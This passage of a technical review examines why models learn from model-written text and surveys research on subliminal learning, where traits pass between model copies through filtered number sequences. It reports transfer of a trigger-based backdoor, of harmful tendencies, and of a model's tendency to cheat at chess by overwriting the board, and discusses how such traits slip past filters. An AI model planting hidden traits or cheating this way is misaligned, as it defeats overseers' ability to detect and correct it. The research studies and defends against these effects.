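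Alemohammad and colleagues also trained the student on an equal amount of text from Common Corpus, a public multilingual collection. This text must have been far more predictable than text at 9 nats per token, yet training on it didn't reproduce the gains in mathematics, and programming accuracy steadily fell. A rule that more likely text always trains a model better can't explain these results. But Common Corpus also differs from Qwen's text in subject and language, so the comparison doesn't isolate authorship.

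The evidence is also limited because the students in the source comparison had only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and some of the improvement, notably on GSM8K, faded with further training. The likelihood comparison covers only the student's own text and text from the other family, so it doesn't show whether Qwen2.5 7B's text helped more than Qwen3 8B's because of its lineage or because the student found it more likely.

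### Equal likelihood and the direction of an update

Two texts can have the same likelihood and opposite effects on a model, even when both are coherent. Suppose a model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent. The loss is 2.30 whether the target is B or C, but the gradient with respect to the logits is (0.80, −0.90, 0.10) for B and (0.80, 0.10, −0.90) for C. If B begins a valid step and C begins a mistake, only the update toward B is useful. The likelihood account is therefore credible only as a rule of thumb about similar, equally correct answers.

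Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Can Help Itself*, express the missing quantity as a formula. Let $J(\theta)$ be a model's expected accuracy with weights $\theta$, and let $g$ be the direction in which the training text moves the weights. For a small step $\eta$,

$$J(\theta+\eta g)-J(\theta)\approx \eta\,\nabla J(\theta)^{\top}g$$

Accuracy rises if $g$ points partly in the same direction as $\nabla J$, the direction that raises accuracy fastest. This property, called gradient alignment, depends on both the text and the current weights, so the same text can help one model and harm another. Alemohammad and colleagues hypothesize that texts from related models produce better-aligned updates, but they didn't measure the alignment.

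Li, Zhao and colleagues also provide evidence against the strict authorship account. They repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on its own unfiltered answers to mathematics problems, using the updated model to write each new batch. After 600 updates, they froze the trained model and trained a fresh copy of the original model on its answers. For comparison, they trained another fresh copy on new answers from the frozen original, which was identical to that copy at the start of training.

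The copy trained on the original model's answers scored 40.7 percent on MATH-500, and the copy trained on the descendant's answers scored 64.9 percent. When both models' answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.3, the copies scored 50.2 and 67.1 percent, respectively. A model can therefore learn much more from a descendant's text than from its own. Better content may explain part of the difference, because in a sample of the answers generated at that temperature, 49 percent of the descendant's were correct, compared with 37 percent of the original's.

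The procedure, like that of Alemohammad and colleagues, worked best for Qwen models. Li, Zhao and colleagues tried it on nine models and compared each with its version before this training, at the best sampling temperature. The average of accuracy with 1, 8 and 32 attempts rose by 11.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math 7B and 6.7 for Qwen2.5 7B. The other seven changes were small enough to be due to chance, including a gain of 1.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and a loss of 1.2 for its instruction-tuned version. Every model trained on its own text, so authorship alone can't explain why only two clearly improved.

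### Self-aligned perplexity

If ordinary perplexity poorly measures how well a text suits a model, a better measure might still support the likelihood account. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) propose one in *Efficiently Selecting Response Generation Strategies for Synthetic Data Construction by Self-Aligned Perplexity*. The pre-publication version, *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, showed that repetitive answers can have low perplexity.

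Their starting point is that perplexity considers only the exact wording of an answer. A model may be familiar with an answer's approach and style but express them in many different ways, each with a low probability. They define the familiarity of a candidate answer $\hat y$ as its average similarity to the answers $y$ that the model would write:

$$F(\hat y)=\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,s(y,\hat y)$$

Here $s$ measures similarity in meaning. If $s$ is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, $F$ is just the probability of $\hat y$. Calculating $F$ with a realistic $s$ would require many samples and a way to compare them, so self-aligned perplexity approximates it in three steps:

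1. The model answers each question in a small sample, for example 50 questions.
2. To score a candidate answer to one question, the researchers put the model's own answer to a different question in the prompt, with an instruction to follow its style.
3. They compute the perplexity of the candidate with this longer prompt, then average over the sample.

If $y_{i+1}$ is the model's answer to the next question, the score of candidate $\hat y_i$ with $N$ tokens is

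$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(\hat y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i+1},\,\hat y_{i,<t})\right)$$

The example comes from another question, so it shows the model's style without giving away the answer. In one case, Mistral 7B scored 62.7 percent on GSM8K after training on step-by-step answers and 59.2 percent after training on Claude's ordinary ones. Claude's answers were more familiar to the model as measured by ordinary perplexity (1.96 against 2.09, where lower means more familiar), but the step-by-step answers were more familiar as measured by self-aligned perplexity (2.26 against 2.45), which matches the training results.

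The overall improvement is modest. Ren, Chen and Liu used the measure to choose among several ways of producing answers for three student models, on tasks ranging from mathematics to tool use. The students averaged 64.2 percent with the chosen answers, 63.0 percent across all the methods and about 63.5 percent with the best single method. On tasks where additional data clearly helped, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.42, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

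Self-aligned perplexity is still a likelihood, computed with a different prompt. Its advantage over ordinary perplexity suggests that matching a model's style matters in a way ordinary perplexity doesn't measure. It doesn't show that a model has to have written the text itself, because GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the candidate answers.

### The fit between teacher and student

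Comparisons of many teachers also show that neither likelihood nor the teacher's skill is enough to predict how well a student will learn. Yang and colleagues tested eleven teachers with five students. The student's accuracy after training had an average correlation of only 0.23 with the teacher's own accuracy, and 0.49 with average surprisal per token under the student. Of the six teachers compared for Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-OSS 20B wrote the least predictable solutions and was the worst teacher.

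Yang and colleagues argue that a good solution should contain tokens that are unexpected but that the student still ranks near the top. They divide the sum of the tokens' ranks by the sum of their surprisals, and lower values are better. A token with a probability of 1 percent has a surprisal of 4.61, so its ratio is 0.65 if the student ranks it third and 4.3 if the student ranks it twentieth. This measure had a correlation of 0.86 with student accuracy. When the researchers used it to choose one of 33 solutions to each problem, Qwen2.5 7B reached 53.2 percent, compared with 46.4 percent for the most predictable solutions and 45.7 percent for random ones.

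The measure needs a cap on ranks because a very unlikely token can rank in the tens of thousands. Lowering the cap from 100 to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.70, so the measure's success depends partly on the cap. Still, two solutions with equal surprisal can differ greatly in rank, so an explanation based on likelihood should also include rank.

The same experiments offer little support for the lineage account. If shared history mattered, Qwen teachers should have a larger advantage over a Llama-based teacher when the student is a Qwen model. Qwen3 8B's solutions beat those of Nemotron-Super, a Llama-Nemotron model, by 3.7 points when the student was Qwen2.5 7B and by 2.8 points when it was Llama 3.1 8B. With Qwen3 4B as the teacher, the leads were 3.5 and 4.5 points, so the advantage was not consistently larger for the Qwen student. This is a weak test, though, because Nemotron's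 later training may have replaced much of the style it inherited from Llama.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, found an advantage for related teachers. They trained five small base models on general instructions with answers from twenty models. Qwen and Gemma students did relatively well with answers from their own families, and Gemma 2 2B did best with answers from its own instruction-tuned version. A larger teacher in the same family was often no better. For example, Llama 3.1 70B's answers trained students better than Llama 3.1 405B's.

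Perplexity under the student was again a poor guide to the best teacher in that study, with an average correlation of 0.43 and almost none for Qwen2.5 3B. Xu and colleagues combined quality and fit by dividing the score $r$ that a separate model gave the answers by a penalty for their average loss $L$ under the student:

$$\text{adjusted reward}=\frac{r}{1+3L}$$

The adjusted score had a correlation of 0.89 with the students' results, and the quality score alone had a correlation of 0.87, so fit added little in this comparison.

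The best teacher can also depend on the stage of training. *Ministral 3* (2026) found that Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3 when a small model was learning from general text. In later training on instructions, the small models benefited more from a stronger teacher, Mistral Medium 3.1.

### Small students and long reasoning

A student model's size affects how much it can learn from detailed reasoning. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten models on answers to the 7,500 training problems of MATH. In one comparison, QwQ 32B Preview wrote long solutions that try several ideas and revise them, and Qwen2.5 32B wrote short ones. In a second comparison, Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen2.5 3B wrote the answers. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

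| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

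Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions, and larger ones from long solutions. The smallest students also did better with the 3B teacher than with the 72B teacher. This held even for Llama 3.2 1B, and both teachers were Qwen models, so a shared model family can't explain the result. Qwen2.5 3B, which was itself the 3B teacher, scored 39.4 percent after training on its own answers and 39.7 percent after training on the 72B model's answers, so authorship brought no visible advantage.

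A small amount of difficult text still helped. Qwen2.5 3B scored 45.9 percent after training on a mixture of one part long solutions to four parts short ones, higher than after training on either kind alone. The tokens whose ranks changed most after training on long solutions or on the larger teacher's answers were mainly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". Part of a student model's training may therefore go toward learning the teacher's style.

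*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separated style from content within each answer. GPT-OSS 120B wrote the parts that solve a programming problem, and the student, Qwen3 8B, wrote the connecting phrases and the final answer. The models took turns writing up to 20 tokens, and a small classifier cut off each turn where the text switched between style and content. The table shows accuracy on two programming tests.

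| Answers used to train Qwen3 8B | LiveCodeBench v5 | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.1 | 18.8 |
| Student's own, best of five | 54.6 | 18.3 |
| Student's own, written with a teacher's answer in view | 51.5 | 14.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B's | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| Student's reasoning, GPT-OSS's final answer | 35.3 | 14.0 |
| Teacher's content in the student's style | 62.9 | 25.4 |

Only the combined answers improved the student on both tests. The student's own answers didn't help, and a stronger model's answers harmed it considerably, so the gain required both new content and familiar wording. But the student's own phrases are also likely under the student, so this result fits the likelihood and authorship accounts equally well. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by letting the student choose the most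 predictable continuations as a stronger teacher writes. The student's own solutions had even lower perplexity but contained little that was new to it.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A decisive experiment would compare coherent, correct answers to the same questions from different authors, with perplexity held constant. Paraphrasing GPT-4's answers changed perplexity but kept the author the same, while selecting the most probable answers from a mixed collection lets both vary.

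The student could be a model of about a billion parameters, small enough for researchers to train a twin from scratch. The twin would learn from the same data by the same method but start from different random weights. It would write much like the student without sharing its initial weights. The other authors would be a lightly fine-tuned copy of the student, an unrelated model and several people. The accounts make different predictions about answers of equal perplexity:

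| Author | Likelihood | Authorship | Shared initial weights | Shared training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student | Same | Best | Best | Best |
| Fine-tuned copy | Same | Worse | Nearly as good | Nearly as good |
| Twin with other initial weights | Same | Worse | Worse | Nearly as good |
| Unrelated model or person | Same | Worse | Worse | Worse |

The twin is important because the lineage account could mean either shared weights or shared training. Traits can reportedly pass between copies of a model through unrelated data, which suggests that shared weights matter. The Qwen2.5 7B result points to shared training instead.

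Each author would answer every question many times. The researchers would check the reasoning as well as the result, put all answers into one format and select sets of similar length. The sets should also have similar distributions of token surprisal and rank, so that one doesn't contain a few extremely unlikely words while another is evenly unusual. Matching average perplexity alone wouldn't ensure this, as the nine-nat comparison shows. Repeating the comparison at several average perplexities, such as 1.5, 2.5 and 4, would show whether an author's effect depends on how predictable the text is.

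An author's text could still be better for reasons that have nothing to do with the student. To control for this, the unrelated model should also serve as a student. If $A_{s,a}$ is the accuracy of student $s$ after training on text by author $a$, the relevant quantity for models 1 and 2 is

$$(A_{1,1}-A_{1,2})-(A_{2,1}-A_{2,2})$$

If model 1 writes better answers, both students gain equally from them and the result is zero. A positive value means each student has a relative advantage with its own text. At about 40 percent accuracy, measuring a 2-point gap between two models with a sampling error of 1 point takes about 4,800 test questions, and this four-way comparison takes about twice as many. Using the same questions for every model would reduce these numbers.

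Before training, the researchers should also calculate how well each text's gradient aligns with the gradient of accuracy on separate questions. If alignment predicts the results and knowing the author doesn't improve the prediction, authorship matters only because some authors more often write text that moves the student toward higher accuracy. The researchers would also need to test several learning rates and stopping points.

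Selecting human and student answers with equal perplexity could make the experiment underestimate the effect of authorship in ordinary data. The selected human answers will be unusually machine-like, and the selected student answers will be unusual for the student. Testing a second collection of answers without matching would show how much of the original difference the selection had removed.

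## Traits passed between copies of a model through unrelated data

Suppose a developer instructs a model to love owls, has it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tunes another copy of the same model on those numbers. The copy may then name the owl as its favourite animal, although the fine-tuning text never mentioned animals. Cloud, Le and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in April 2026.

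The procedure is a form of context distillation. The instruction to love owls changes the numbers the model writes, but in ways that a person or language model checking them wouldn't normally notice.

### The basic experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, follow the usual procedure:

1. The teacher receives a system prompt stating, for example, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
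2. It continues short lists of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. A filter discards any continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers collect 10,000 that pass.
4. The student, which starts as the same model without the cat prompt, trains on these continuations with ordinary SFT.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

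A control student trains on numbers from a teacher without the trait, which shows whether number training alone changes the answers.

The effect can be very large. Feng, Springer and colleagues (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. In the most favourable setting, which used a very small LoRA adapter, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time. When training changed all the weights, it did so only 3 percent of the time. Questions about favourites can miss some of the effect. Many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in replies to everyday requests.

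Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. In another experiment, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. According to a Japanese-language summary by Nature Asia, students trained on its number sequences also produced harmful output, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

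A model acquired the trait when Cloud and colleagues trained it on the data, but not when they put the data in its prompt. Single numbers may be an exception. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding by Zur and colleagues that putting "087" in a prompt can make a model favour owls.

### A theorem about shared initial weights

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a student that imitates a teacher with the same initial weights moves in a direction aligned with the teacher's training. The proof applies to any inputs, including those unrelated to what the teacher learned.

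Let $\theta_0$ be the shared initial weights and $L_T$ the teacher's objective, such as its loss on answers that name owls.

1. The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent, which moves its weights to $\theta_0+\varepsilon a$, where $a=-\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$.
2. On any input $x$, this changes the teacher's outputs by about $\varepsilon Ja$. The matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs on $x$ with respect to each weight.
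3. The student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes a step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs on $x$ and the teacher's. Up to a constant, the direction of this step is $b=J^\top(\varepsilon Ja)$.
4. The overlap between the two directions is a squared length, so it cannot be negative:

$$a^\top b=\varepsilon\,a^\top J^\top Ja=\varepsilon\,\lVert Ja\rVert^2\ge 0$$

5. A student step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the teacher's objective by about $-\eta\varepsilon\lVert Ja\rVert^2$, which is zero or a reduction.

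If the student matches probabilities with the cross-entropy loss, a weighted squared length replaces the plain one, and it can't be negative either.

A model with only two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows why the initial weights have to match. Suppose its logit for "owl" is $u+v$ and its logit for some number is $u-0.5v$. Training the teacher to output "owl" raises both weights by 0.1, which also raises the number's logit by 0.05. The student copies only the change in the number's logit. A step of size 1 changes its weights by 0.05 and −0.025, so its "owl" logit rises by 0.025. Suppose another model computes the number's logit as $-u+0.5v$. When it copies the same rise of 0.05, its weights change by −0.05 and 0.025, so its "owl" logit falls by 0.025.

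Real fine-tuning violates the assumptions in several ways:

- The teacher usually gets its trait from a system prompt, so its weights don't change at all. Teachers that researchers have fine-tuned to have a trait can also pass it on.
- The student takes many steps. In the experiments of Feng and colleagues, one pass through 10,000 examples took about 150.
- The student trains on sampled tokens instead of the teacher's probabilities. The two give the same gradient on average, but a filter that discards some of the samples removes this guarantee.
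- Adam rescales the gradient for each weight, and LoRA allows only some changes to the weights. Either can turn the student's step away from the direction in the proof.

The theorem also doesn't determine how large the effect is. If the teacher's training leaves its outputs on the chosen inputs unchanged, $Ja$ is zero and the student learns nothing.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small image classifier, where the conditions are closer to those of the theorem. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts with the weights the teacher had before training, and trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It learns to classify digits without training on any digit images or labels.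 This works because all 13 outputs depend on the same hidden layers, so the teacher's training also changes the extra outputs. The effect appears in such networks after even a single step of plain gradient descent.

### Which parts of the text transmit the trait

In number sequences, a few tokens account for most of the effect. Schrodi and colleagues (2026) identified "divergence tokens", which occur where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Training only on these tokens preserved the transfer, and masking them mostly removed it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much a trait prompt changed each token's log-probability. On average, five tokens per sequence accounted for 67 percent of the total change when the trait was a love of owls and 71 percent when it was malicious responses.

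Removing divergence tokens is also the most effective defence in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), which compares ways of cleaning the training data. Discarding whole examples didn't help consistently, though removing only a tenth of them sometimes helped considerably. Finding divergence tokens requires comparing the teacher with others that have different traits, so developers can't easily use this method unless they know which trait to look for. Masking tokens by perplexity, which protected models from forgetting, wouldn't necessarily help, because a token can be quite likely under the student even if a teacher with another trait would not have chosen it.

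Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some words and numbers are entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". Entanglement can't fully explain how traits transfer, because Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after excluding entangled tokens from training.

The order of the numbers matters more in some models than in others. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's continuations. They then replaced every number in an ordinary model's continuations with one drawn at random with those frequencies. In small Pythia models, training on the altered continuations produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer, compared with 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. In earlier experiments, shuffling the teacher's numbers across all its responses, which kept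 their frequencies but removed their order, sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma.

Paraphrasing has a similarly mixed record. Schrodi and colleagues found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed the effect. But Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a biased teacher can also transmit a trait by paraphrasing other text.

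### Steering vectors as an explanation

Blank and colleagues used the model's activations, the internal values it computes for each token, to explain how numbers can transmit a preference. They averaged the difference between the teacher's activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral one. Adding this average, called a steering vector, to a model's activations can change its behaviour.

Adding this vector to an ordinary model, with no trait prompt, produced numbers that passed on the trait. Removing the vector from a teacher that had the trait prompt almost eliminated the transfer. During training, the student's activations shifted in nearly the same direction as the teacher's, and undoing that shift after training removed more than half of the effect. According to Blank and colleagues, the vector makes the model talk about cats and also changes its number choices in ways specific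 to that model. The filter removes all talk of cats, but the student can still learn the vector from the numbers.

The explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. For four animals, including rabbits and frogs, adding the vector did not make Qwen2.5 7B prefer the animal, and students did not acquire the preference. Feng and colleagues later transferred preferences for rabbits and frogs to the same model by using a smaller LoRA adapter and a better learning rate. They counted how often the model mentioned the animal in everyday answers instead of how often it named the animal as its favourite, so the results are not exactly comparable. Still, some traits that seemed impossible to transfer may only have needed different training settings.

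### Disputes over the training settings

Several groups have reported that subliminal learning disappears under certain conditions. Nief and colleagues called it an artifact of LoRA. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and the strongest transfer at intermediate LoRA ranks, for example 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. The rank is the number of independent directions in which a LoRA addition can change each weight matrix.

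Feng and colleagues attribute this pattern to using one learning rate for every rank, when low ranks need a higher one. Once they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. The amount of data also mattered. With 500,000 different sequences, students at every rank acquired the preference for cats, as did students with all their weights trained. Repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times was much less effective at high ranks than training twice on 25,800 different ones.

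These results show that the effect doesn't require LoRA, but not how often it occurs in ordinary training. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest trait among students that still wrote coherent text. When they instead chose the rate with the lowest loss on new number sequences, as a developer might, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred, but those for owls and dogs hardly did at any rank.

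Methods that keep a fine-tuned model close to its starting point often reduce forgetting, but they can also strengthen the transfer. A student trained on 10,000 sequences at rank 128 never named the cat as its favourite animal. When Feng and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, the student named the cat 78 percent of the time. They suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change that explains many sequences at once, whereas memorising each sequence takes a more complicated change. A penalty or a low rank makes memorising harder.

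Studies also disagree about whether transfer requires an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain gradient descent and concluded that language models need an adaptive optimiser. Nief and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues all found transfer without one, usually with a much higher learning rate. Their results are easier to reconcile with the theorem, whose proof uses plain gradient descent.

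The effect can depend on prompt text that has no apparent connection to the trait. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt, which introduces the model by name. The student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4 percent of the time with the same system prompt and 12.9 percent with none. In students trained on other animal preferences, switching off the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" largely removed the effect. Part of the preference apparently depended on words that were present throughout training.

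Replications also conflict on particular models and animals. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues found it in Llama 3.1 8B. Nief and colleagues also found no transfer for dolphins in Qwen, while Feng and colleagues transferred a preference for dolphins to Qwen. Sometimes the student acquires a related trait instead. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves often named the wolverine, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that groups of related traits recur across models and kinds of data.

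### Students with different initial weights

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. For example, a GPT-4.1 teacher's preference for owls did not pass to a Qwen student. Later experiments found exceptions, mostly weak ones. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen2.5 7B teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the LoRA settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

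To separate the effects of initial weights and training data, Tang and colleagues used Pythia models with 160 million parameters that differed in their initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. Some released models that were supposed to have different initial weights did not, so the researchers trained new ones. They also tested OLMo models trained on different collections of text. Their first measure is the share of students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student. The second is the median rise in the animal's probability among only those students, so it overstates the typical effect.

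| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median rise among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different data | 37 | 2.1 |
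| OLMo, different initial weights, same data | 48 | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37 | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every condition, so shared initial weights are not necessary. But it was far stronger between copies of the same finished model than between models that shared only their initial weights or only their data. The preference passed only weakly between Pythia models with different initial weights and the same data order, which closely resemble the twin in the proposed test of lineage. Sharing initial weights helped more than sharing the data order in Pythia, while sharing the data helped slightly more in OLMo. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

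A preference can pass easily from one model to another but hardly at all in reverse, even if both have the same size and design. According to Tang and colleagues, this is because models develop the ability to transmit a preference and the ability to acquire one at different times in their original training.

With on-policy distillation, preferences can pass between different models much more easily. Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary text, removed continuations that mentioned the relevant animal, and trained the students to match the teacher's probabilities for every token. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the teacher can give "bear" a higher probability at a position where the student wrote another word, and the student then learns this directly. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing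 animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer. Almost nothing then passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one. Filtering the text is therefore not enough to prevent transfer when the student also trains on the teacher's probabilities.

Preferences also pass between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. In an experiment that Draganov and colleagues (2026) call phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference for something such as Catholicism answers general instructions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to refer to it. Feng and colleagues still found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 of the remaining answers. When they generated new answers and filtered them with a different language model, rank-1 students named Catholicism about half as often. Transfer between unrelated models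 through ordinary text may therefore depend partly on clues that a more careful filter could catch.

### Skills, hidden triggers and cheating

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a short prompt can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits, always with a teacher and student derived from the same model.

The researchers first trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters in strings of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3 to 97.6 percent. This teacher then answered 11,000 general instructions, and the researchers removed any text about counting or spelling. A student trained on the answers counted correctly 44.1 percent of the time. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6 percent, so the instructions did not teach counting. When the researchers repeated the experiment using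 LoRA only on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, the student reached 59.8 percent.

A newly learned skill was harder to transfer. The teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which the original model could not do. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text learned the answer format but nothing about the network. When a student was trained on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position, its predictions explained 38 percent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher. A single steering vector matched this student on inputs like those used to train the teacher but did much worse on inputs outside that range, so the student had learned more than a single vector could represent.

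Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The teacher responded in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number sequences, the student responded in French to 23.5 percent of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's.

In the experiment closest to misaligned behavior, the model played chess against a program it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The researchers used a steering vector to make the teacher cheat, then trained students on its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Students trained on numbers from an unsteered model or from models with random steering vectors tried to cheat in at most 7.3 percent. Number sequences can therefore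 pass on a tendency to act in a certain way, not just to name something.

### Likelihood and authorship in subliminal learning

The control students train on samples from the same model they start as and don't acquire the preference, so predictable text isn't enough to transmit a trait. Transmission depends on the difference between the teacher's choices and the student's, even when that difference is too small to make the text look unusual. The number sequences also contain no correct solutions or useful methods, whereas the benefits of training on model-written answers often depended on the answers' content.

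A student can also learn to predict the teacher's text without acquiring the teacher's trait. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the French backdoor, students trained with LoRA and students trained on all their weights matched the teacher's probabilities equally well, but only the LoRA students acquired the backdoor. Two students can therefore fit the same text through different internal changes, only one of which includes the trait.

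The teacher doesn't have to write the text at all. Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) developed logit-linear selection, which chooses examples from an existing collection where each prompt $x$ has a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. For a system prompt $s$ such as "You really love owls", each pair receives the score

$$w=\ln\frac{p(y^+\mid x,s)}{p(y^+\mid x)}-\ln\frac{p(y^-\mid x,s)}{p(y^-\mid x)}$$

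The score is high if the system prompt makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. If the prompt raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 1.0 and that of the rejected response by 0.2, the score is 0.8. Training a student with DPO on the highest-scoring pairs can give it the preference described in the system prompt. Feng and colleagues reproduced this with pairs of answers that people wrote on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. The model's probabilities only determined which pairs the student trained on.

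## Whether a model's own text is an unusually effective way to change its behaviour

Subliminal learning shows that text written by a model can change how a copy of that model behaves, even when the text looks irrelevant. It doesn't show that such text works better than text from elsewhere. To test that, researchers would need to try to produce the same behaviour with a model's own text and with another author's, then compare the results.

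### Four measures of effectiveness

Text can be an effective means of changing behaviour in four ways.

- Change per example is how much more often the model shows the behaviour after training on a given number of examples.
- Spread is how far the behaviour extends to situations that the training text didn't cover.
- Persistence is the share of the change that remains after later training on something else. If training raises a behaviour from 5 to 45 percent of responses and later training lowers it to 25 percent, half of the change has persisted.
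- Difficulty of detection has two parts. A reader may find nothing wrong with the training text, and tests of the trained model may find nothing wrong with its behaviour.

Fine-tuning text can change a model's behaviour a lot per example and still be easy to detect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attacks in which 100 malicious examples removed a model's safeguards and 340 did the same to GPT-4. Anyone who read those examples would notice that they were malicious.

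### The argument and its premises

The case for treating a model's own text as unusually effective has four premises:

1. A model learns from text in its own output distribution at least as well as from other text.
2. Training on such text does less damage to other abilities, so standard benchmarks reveal less of what has changed.
3. Text from other copies of the same model counts as text from its own distribution.
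4. Such text enters training in large quantities, through logs of conversations, transcripts of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and self-training.

If all four are true, a tendency that appears in one copy of a model could spread to later versions without anyone intending or noticing it. The experiments on accuracy and forgetting support parts of the first two premises, but they mostly measured mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Claims about conduct, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, need separate evidence.

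### Why ordinary output changes little

The main objection is that a model's ordinary text mostly reflects what the model already does. Unfiltered samples give an average gradient of zero, and a model by definition rarely writes text that shows behaviour new to it.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *ThinkSafe* when they tried to train reasoning models to refuse harmful requests using the models' own answers. In one version, the model answered each prompt five times without special instructions, and the researchers kept the prompt only if a safety classifier accepted all five answers. They scored models by averaging the rate of harmful responses on three tests with the rate of refusals on harmless requests, so a lower score is better. Qwen3 8B's score worsened from 19.6 to 21.3 after this training.

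The filter helps explain the failure. If a model answers a prompt safely with probability $a$, the prompt stays in the data with probability $a^5$. That is 77 percent when $a$ is 0.95 but only 3 percent when $a$ is 0.5, so the training set consisted mostly of prompts the model already handled well.

Training a model on its own text can change its behaviour if a special prompt guides what it writes. In their main method, Lee and colleagues told the model that each harmful request was harmful and that it should refuse, then trained it on the accepted answers without this instruction. Qwen3 8B's score fell to 4.5, even though the original model had written every answer.

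Selection can have the same effect as a prompt. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability of a response without an instruction $s$, and $p(y \mid x, s)$ its probability with the instruction. Suppose a filter keeps ordinary responses at a rate proportional to

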